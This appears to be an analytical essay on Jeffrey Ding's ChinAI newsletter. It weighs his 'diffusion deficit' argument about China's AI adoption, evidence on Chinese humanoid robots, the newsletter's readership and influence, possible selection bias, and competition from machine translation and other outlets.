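The lesson about Microsoft Research Asia is still accurate as history but describes the present less well. In November 2024 Ding linked to a finding that two of the five companies that "cultivate" the most Chinese AI entrepreneurs are foreign. But issue #250 had already linked to a report that Microsoft was debating what to do with its AI laboratory in China. ETO's *DeepSeek energizes China's chipmakers* (2025) later relayed a Leiphone report that a different Microsoft laboratory, in Shanghai, had closed.

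DeepSeek's staff are further evidence that China now trains its own researchers. Fortune (2026) cites a Hoover Institution and Stanford study, which found that nearly everyone who wrote DeepSeek's five foundational papers had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied in the United States, and most of those had returned home. The study calls this a "one-way knowledge transfer." Ding's account of Zhou Ming described an exchange that benefited both sides, but the DeepSeek figures suggest that the American side now gains less.

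### The diffusion deficit

In his later work, Ding argues that China has a different weakness, a diffusion deficit, meaning that it is worse at spreading AI through its economy than at producing advances in it. DeepSeek's success does not refute this claim, because a Chinese laboratory could build an excellent model even if most Chinese factories did not use it.

Ding's essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology, which economists define as one that keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and brings benefits that depend on further inventions in those industries. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only after people had reorganized factories and invented household appliances. If AI is like this, the country that first invents something may gain less than the country that uses it most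 widely.

His historical evidence includes the second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1914. He argues that the United States rose by adapting machine tools to almost every branch of industry, rather than by dominating new sectors such as chemicals and electricity. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts helped it sustain faster growth than Britain or Germany.

For China, he relies largely on the spread of earlier digital technology:

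| Measure | Finding | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized Chinese companies using cloud hosting | 5 percent | 2013 |
| Companies' adoption of cloud computing | over 85 percent in the United States, less than half that rate in China | 2018 |
| AI papers with authors from both universities and companies | more than twice as many in the United States as in China | 2015–2019 |
| Small and medium-sized Chinese companies with projects that use data-based predictions | under 10 percent | 2020 report |

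Cloud computing matters because many companies get their AI through it. Ding attributes part of the gap to the state's rules. Censorship and requirements to store data inside China made foreign cloud services hard to access, and large state-owned companies hesitated to hand over their data. In April 2023 regulators proposed that developers of generative AI verify the truthfulness of their training data, which is close to impossible for text scraped from the internet. They later relaxed some of the provisions.

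He also reports that China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and that a government ministry put the shortfall at five million. This is compatible with the study of DeepSeek's researchers, because a country can train enough scientists for a few top laboratories and still lack the ordinary engineers needed to make a model work in a provincial hospital.

Ding concedes that the gap is not unique to China. In a 2024 survey of six countries, which did not include China, only 7 percent of American respondents and 1 percent of Japanese ones used ChatGPT every day. He also grants that China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very successfully. The bigger weakness is that every row of the table predates ChatGPT, and companies may take up language models faster than they took up cloud computing. Ding cites newer evidence, a 2023 Leiphone report that described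 an "impassable chasm" between large models and their use in industry, but it does not compare China with other countries.

The scholar Huang Ping takes nearly the opposite view. In Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang argues that China does not need to make the first breakthroughs, because its advantage lies in scaling up applications. It has an enormous market, complete industrial supply chains, and a government that can tell its own companies and departments to create demand. The AI+ Initiative shows that Beijing wants to use this advantage, but it is not yet evidence of adoption. Arcesati warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that an all-in embrace of AI "is no guarantee of success."

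The most visible evidence against Ding has come from DeepSeek's rapid spread in 2025 and from Chinese robots. On DeepSeek, he responds that the all-in-one machines were short-lived. That fairly answers anyone who relied on installation counts, but a hospital that gave up its machine may have kept using DeepSeek over the internet.

The robots come up whenever he gives a talk. According to Ding (2026), in *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector*, there is always a man in the audience who asks about China's advantage in embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body. Ding dedicated the August issue to him and translated an investigation by the business publication *LatePost*. Its reporters and the people they interviewed had watched several demonstrations:

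- A robot spent 15 minutes folding a towel and did not finish.
- Another took 70 seconds to move a bearing from a tray to a nearby bin.
- A humanoid took 90 seconds to carry a box to a shelf and put an item down.

The reporters thought the bearing robot would be too slow for a factory even at ten times its speed. Investors valued the company behind one of the demonstrated robots at about $6 billion.

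*LatePost* also reported that Unitree, the best-known Chinese maker of humanoid robots, got less than 10 percent of its 2025 revenue from industrial uses. Half of that came from corporate tours, so work in industry accounted for less than 5 percent. More than 70 percent of its revenue came from research. Some of the research customers were new centers that film robots doing tasks and try to sell the data back to robot makers. Visitors to these centers found idle robots, and one center that had spent 80 million yuan on robots resold some of them to schools.

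State-owned companies often invest in a robot maker, set up a data center with it and then buy its robots. In one company's prospectus, four of the five largest customers were local governments or state-linked organizations. This arrangement is close to what Huang recommends. So far it has brought robot makers revenue, but the robots have done little useful work.

*LatePost*'s findings are a strong reply to the man in the audience. They support the wider thesis less, because the diffusion deficit is partly a comparison with the United States and *LatePost* did not time any American robots. Humanoids are also a small and immature part of AI. Recent figures on how many Chinese and American companies use language models in their daily work would be a better test than the towel example or the 2018 cloud statistics.

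## Who reads ChinAI and what it has changed

ChinAI's readership is small but has grown steadily. Some readership figures come from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The commission heard testimony from Ding in 2019 and 2023 and published a short biography of him each time, the second as USCC's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023).

| Date | Subscribers | Source |
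|---|---|---|
| 2019 | more than 4,000 | USCC |
| 2022 | over 10,000 | ChinAI, fourth anniversary issue |
| February 2023 | more than 12,000 | USCC |
| undated | more than 14,000 | ChinaFile |

The last figure is the highest, so it is probably the newest. Institutions are slow to update such pages. George Washington University, his employer, still gives the early 2023 figure of 12,000 on its page *Jeffrey Ding*. The real number in 2026 may be well above 14,000.

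In 2022, a little over 180 of ChinAI's 10,000 subscribers, about 1.8 percent, paid. Under the tipping model, paying subscribers get nothing extra to read, so the percentage reflects goodwill more than how much readers value the translations. In June 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter listed ChinAI as having "hundreds of paid subscribers," which could mean anywhere from 200 to 900.

Ding was pleased to reach 10,000 subscribers, since "we all like round benchmark numbers," but he wasn't sure he wanted a much bigger audience. He had chosen "slow news" and unsexy topics knowing they would not attract the masses. His goal was a more diverse set of perspectives on Chinese AI, and he thought newsletters dominated by one voice, often a man's, "can be detrimental if they get too big."

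The biographies add that the subscribers include "leading policymakers, scholars, and journalists," but name none of them. The newsletter's archive lists eleven issues from 9 March to 26 May 2026, and the typical one drew about 20 reactions on the site. The issue on CAICT's safety evaluations drew 15, while "Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition" drew 68, more than twice as many as any other issue. One popular issue is weak evidence, but it suggests that even this audience responds most to arguments about an American company.

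### Reach, use and decisions

Ding's lessons from the first year reached the widest audience. *MIT Technology Review* ran a version, which The China Project summarized on 10 April 2019. Nine days later TechNode published another version, Ding (2019), *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*. This is good evidence of reach, because editors thought the material would interest people who had never subscribed, but what those people did with it is unknown.

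Ding also spoke to effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI. *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (2020) is a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people in the effective altruism movement. The episode includes about 20 minutes of careers advice and ends with a recording, about as long, of a talk he gave at one of the movement's conferences. Some listeners were probably deciding whether to work on AI policy, so the talk could have affected what they did next, but the episode isn't evidence that it did.

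Ding and his newsletter have a good reputation among other China specialists, many of whom know one another. DigiChina's *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development* (2020) featured Ding for his "countless hours" of finding and translating Chinese texts. The Wire China's *Jeffrey Ding on the Spread of AI* (2024) calls ChinAI "an indispensable source."

*China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence that people use ChinAI. This long reading list on China and AI safety was built from the readings for a six-week discussion group and updated in June 2025. It includes at least five ChinAI issues. Two compare successive drafts, one of a proposed Chinese AI law and the other of a security standard for generative AI. The list also includes Ding's check on the three safety benchmarks, which he had published only that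 month. For a CAICT report on governing large models, the compilers suggest starting with Concordia AI's coverage and link to Ding's partial translation for anyone who wants more.

The list is not entirely independent of ChinAI. Saad Siddiqui, one of the compilers, wrote one of the listed ChinAI issues and co-wrote another, and Ding commented on drafts of the list. The compilers also say they do not endorse every item as "very good." Still, they had studied China and worked on related issues, and they used the translations to teach newcomers.

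Some readers have gone further and translated articles themselves. On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, a volunteer has translated articles that Ding had previewed in Around the Horn. One, *The Realities of AI Start-Ups in 2025*, compares the current boom with 2015, when a single street in Beijing produced 4.9 new startups a day. Others cover fake AI news in a family's group chat and companies that use more than a billion tokens a day. The volunteer made fairly serious use of Ding's list, spending hours on work it had suggested. These translations also fit his hope for more voices better than additional subscribers would.

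Ding's testimony is the closest link to government in the record. A commission that advises Congress invited him back four years after first hearing him, so it presumably found him worth listening to, though it may have wanted him for his own scholarly publications rather than for ChinAI. The invitation shows that officials had access to his views, but not that a translation changed a decision. Evidence of that would be something like a recommendation that cites the translation, or an official who describes changing course after reading it.

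At least one recent decision went against Ding. In August 2026, he called an American ban on imports of foreign-made advanced robots "counterproductive" and blamed it partly on the kind of hype he had been trying to counter since 2018. The newsletter may still have helped a reader in government understand a Chinese report better, even if it didn't change any policy.

### One person's selection

Ding writes in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)* that the newsletter's purpose is to help people "read the stuff that smart Chinese people are reading and writing." But he decides who is smart, and readers who can't read Chinese can't tell what he passed over.

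ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from the summer of 2026, gives some idea of how widely Ding reads. Its ten articles caught his eye during a scan of his "usual sources." Each came from a different outlet, including a science platform founded by Chinese and Chinese-American scientists, a journal of political and cultural thought, China's largest community of software developers, and an account that he admitted he hadn't "browsed that closely." That is an impressive range for one reader, but it includes only published commentary and reporting, with no research papers, and Ding chose every article according to his own interests.

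Readers' votes correct for Ding's taste only a little, because readers choose from ten articles he has picked, and they have tastes of their own. Two readers who voted in the comments ranked the same two articles highest. One was about companion robots, some of which have return rates of nearly 30 percent. The other was an essay by Ruixiang Li, a researcher at Xiamen University, who argues that American AI giants have become "quasi-sovereign" and that China should not let its own companies do the same. One of the voters admitted being biased towards a third article after taking a course with the professor it featured. Votes from paying subscribers, who made up less than 2 percent of readers in 2022, get extra weight.

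A more serious worry is that Ding may favour texts that support his own thesis. The August issue on robots opens with the diffusion deficit and presents the *LatePost* article as a reply to people who doubt that the deficit exists. In April he had already published an issue with "overhyped embodied AI" in its title. He mocks his imaginary opponent for reading books that "trade on vibes and anecdotes," but the unfolded towel is also an anecdote, and much weaker evidence than *LatePost*'s figures on who buys the robots.

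But Ding also reports Chinese successes. The April translation that warned against underestimating DeepSeek is one example. Another is a Leiphone article in the summer list on LongCat-2.0, a trillion-parameter model that the delivery company Meituan trained entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Ding presented this as a real first and corrected reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu had done the same. Both points were useful to anyone trying to work out how far China still depends on Nvidia.

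The evidence supports a mild tilt in emphasis, which would be fairly easy to measure. Somebody who reads Chinese could sort everything *LatePost* and Leiphone published over a few months by how optimistic it is about Chinese AI, then compare the proportions with those in ChinAI's selections. Without such a count, a reader can check whether Ding translated an article faithfully but not whether the article was typical.

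ChinAI still has the single dominant voice that Ding worried about in 2022, though contributors partly offset it. Three of the issues on the reading list were largely other people's work: Siddiqui's two, and a 2019 translation by Helen Toner, who has also written for CSET, of an article about the AI expert Yi Zeng. But the archive names Ding as the only author of every issue from March to May 2026, and he makes the final choice of what to publish.

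### Machine translation

In March 2024 Ding picked a text that bore directly on his own future. It was Anne (2024), *In the AI era, is translation already dead?*, an article from the Chinese edition of the *Financial Times*, and he used almost the same question as the title of the issue, *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*

The case for "yes" has become stronger since then. Tony Peng, who writes the newsletter Recode China AI, has an AI agent compile and draft most of a weekly digest, which he then checks and edits. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) covered a week in October that was quiet because of a national holiday, but it still drew on 132 stories, 68 of them in Chinese. Its lead item compared reports in both languages of how much money DeepSeek was raising, which ranged from $12 billion to $15 billion. No single translator could get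 through that many stories every week. The agent handles both the language and the volume, which was supposed to be the harder problem.

ChinAI's defenders can point to things that a translated text leaves out. Wagner and colleagues warn that machine translation does not show why an official document uses one word rather than another, a choice that may depend on the term's history in Party ideology. They add that even the government's own English versions sometimes differ meaningfully from the Chinese. The word *anquan* illustrates the first problem, because a program can translate it as "security" throughout a report, leaving the reader unaware that other translations were possible.

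This defence was stronger when translation software worked one sentence at a time. A current language model can explain the ambiguity of *anquan* if asked, but a reader who knows no Chinese may not know to ask. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, likewise argued in January 2025 that responding well to China's advances "requires more than machine-translated headlines." It was looking for donors at the time and had an interest in saying so, but headlines are a poor guide to a long article.

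Ding's benchmark check in June 2025 is a better example of what he adds. Nobody had written that two safety benchmarks had stopped being updated, so there was nothing to translate. He noticed because he had covered the benchmarks before and went back to check on them. An AI agent could do the same search today, probably faster, but somebody would first have to think of looking. Software has removed much of the value of translating Chinese into English, but it has done less to replace the memory and curiosity of a person who has followed the same institutions for eight years.

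### A more crowded field

In 2018 there were few regular English-language sources on Chinese AI. Besides ChinAI, there was DigiChina, which translated policy documents and had published the national AI plan in English the year before, and Jordan Schneider's podcast ChinaEconTalk, the forerunner of ChinaTalk. There were surely others. The podcast's newsletter later did work much like Ding's. In *A Chinese 'AI Winter' on the Horizon?*, Schneider introduced it as translations of Chinese articles about technology, business and political economy, and offered to pay people to help.

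By 2025 and 2026, at least nine publications covered Chinese AI. ChinaTalk had become the largest, and its *Our Year in Review* reports 65,000 subscribers and more than 150 editions in a year. DigiChina was still publishing, and its *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* gathered specialists to interpret Xi's July 2026 speech at the conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's newsletter covered safety. Colville's *China Chatbot 25*, written for the China Media Project, covered Chinese models and the Party's control of information. Peng's digest and *China AI Bulletin* covered the news. Reletter's *AI Under Heaven* entry describes a new newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that uses primary sources to follow how China's AI serves its national goals.

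These outlets vary too much in size for the count to mean much. ChinaTalk's estimates are lower. In January 2025 it estimated that "maybe three people" were writing full time in English about China's AI industry, and at the end of that year that "only a handful of analysts" were working publicly on Chinese technology. Both estimates come from appeals for funding, which gave ChinaTalk a reason to make the field look empty. The first also leaves out anyone with another job, such as a professor who translates articles every week. Still, a longer list of newsletters doesn't necessarily mean that many more people are reading Chinese sources closely.

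The ninth outlet is Scout, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), and comparing the two shows most clearly what ChinAI still offers. Scout provides short English summaries of Chinese articles on many technologies, including rockets and chipmaking machines. Its item numbers had passed 5,500 by February 2026, far more texts than Ding could translate. Among the editors' picks in ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026) is a brief entry on a report by Chinese research institutes about embodied AI. A policymaker reading the entry learns that the report discusses "bottlenecks blocking commercialization." Ding's translation of *LatePost* is more specific, reporting that some of the centers that film robots at work had found no buyers for their data.
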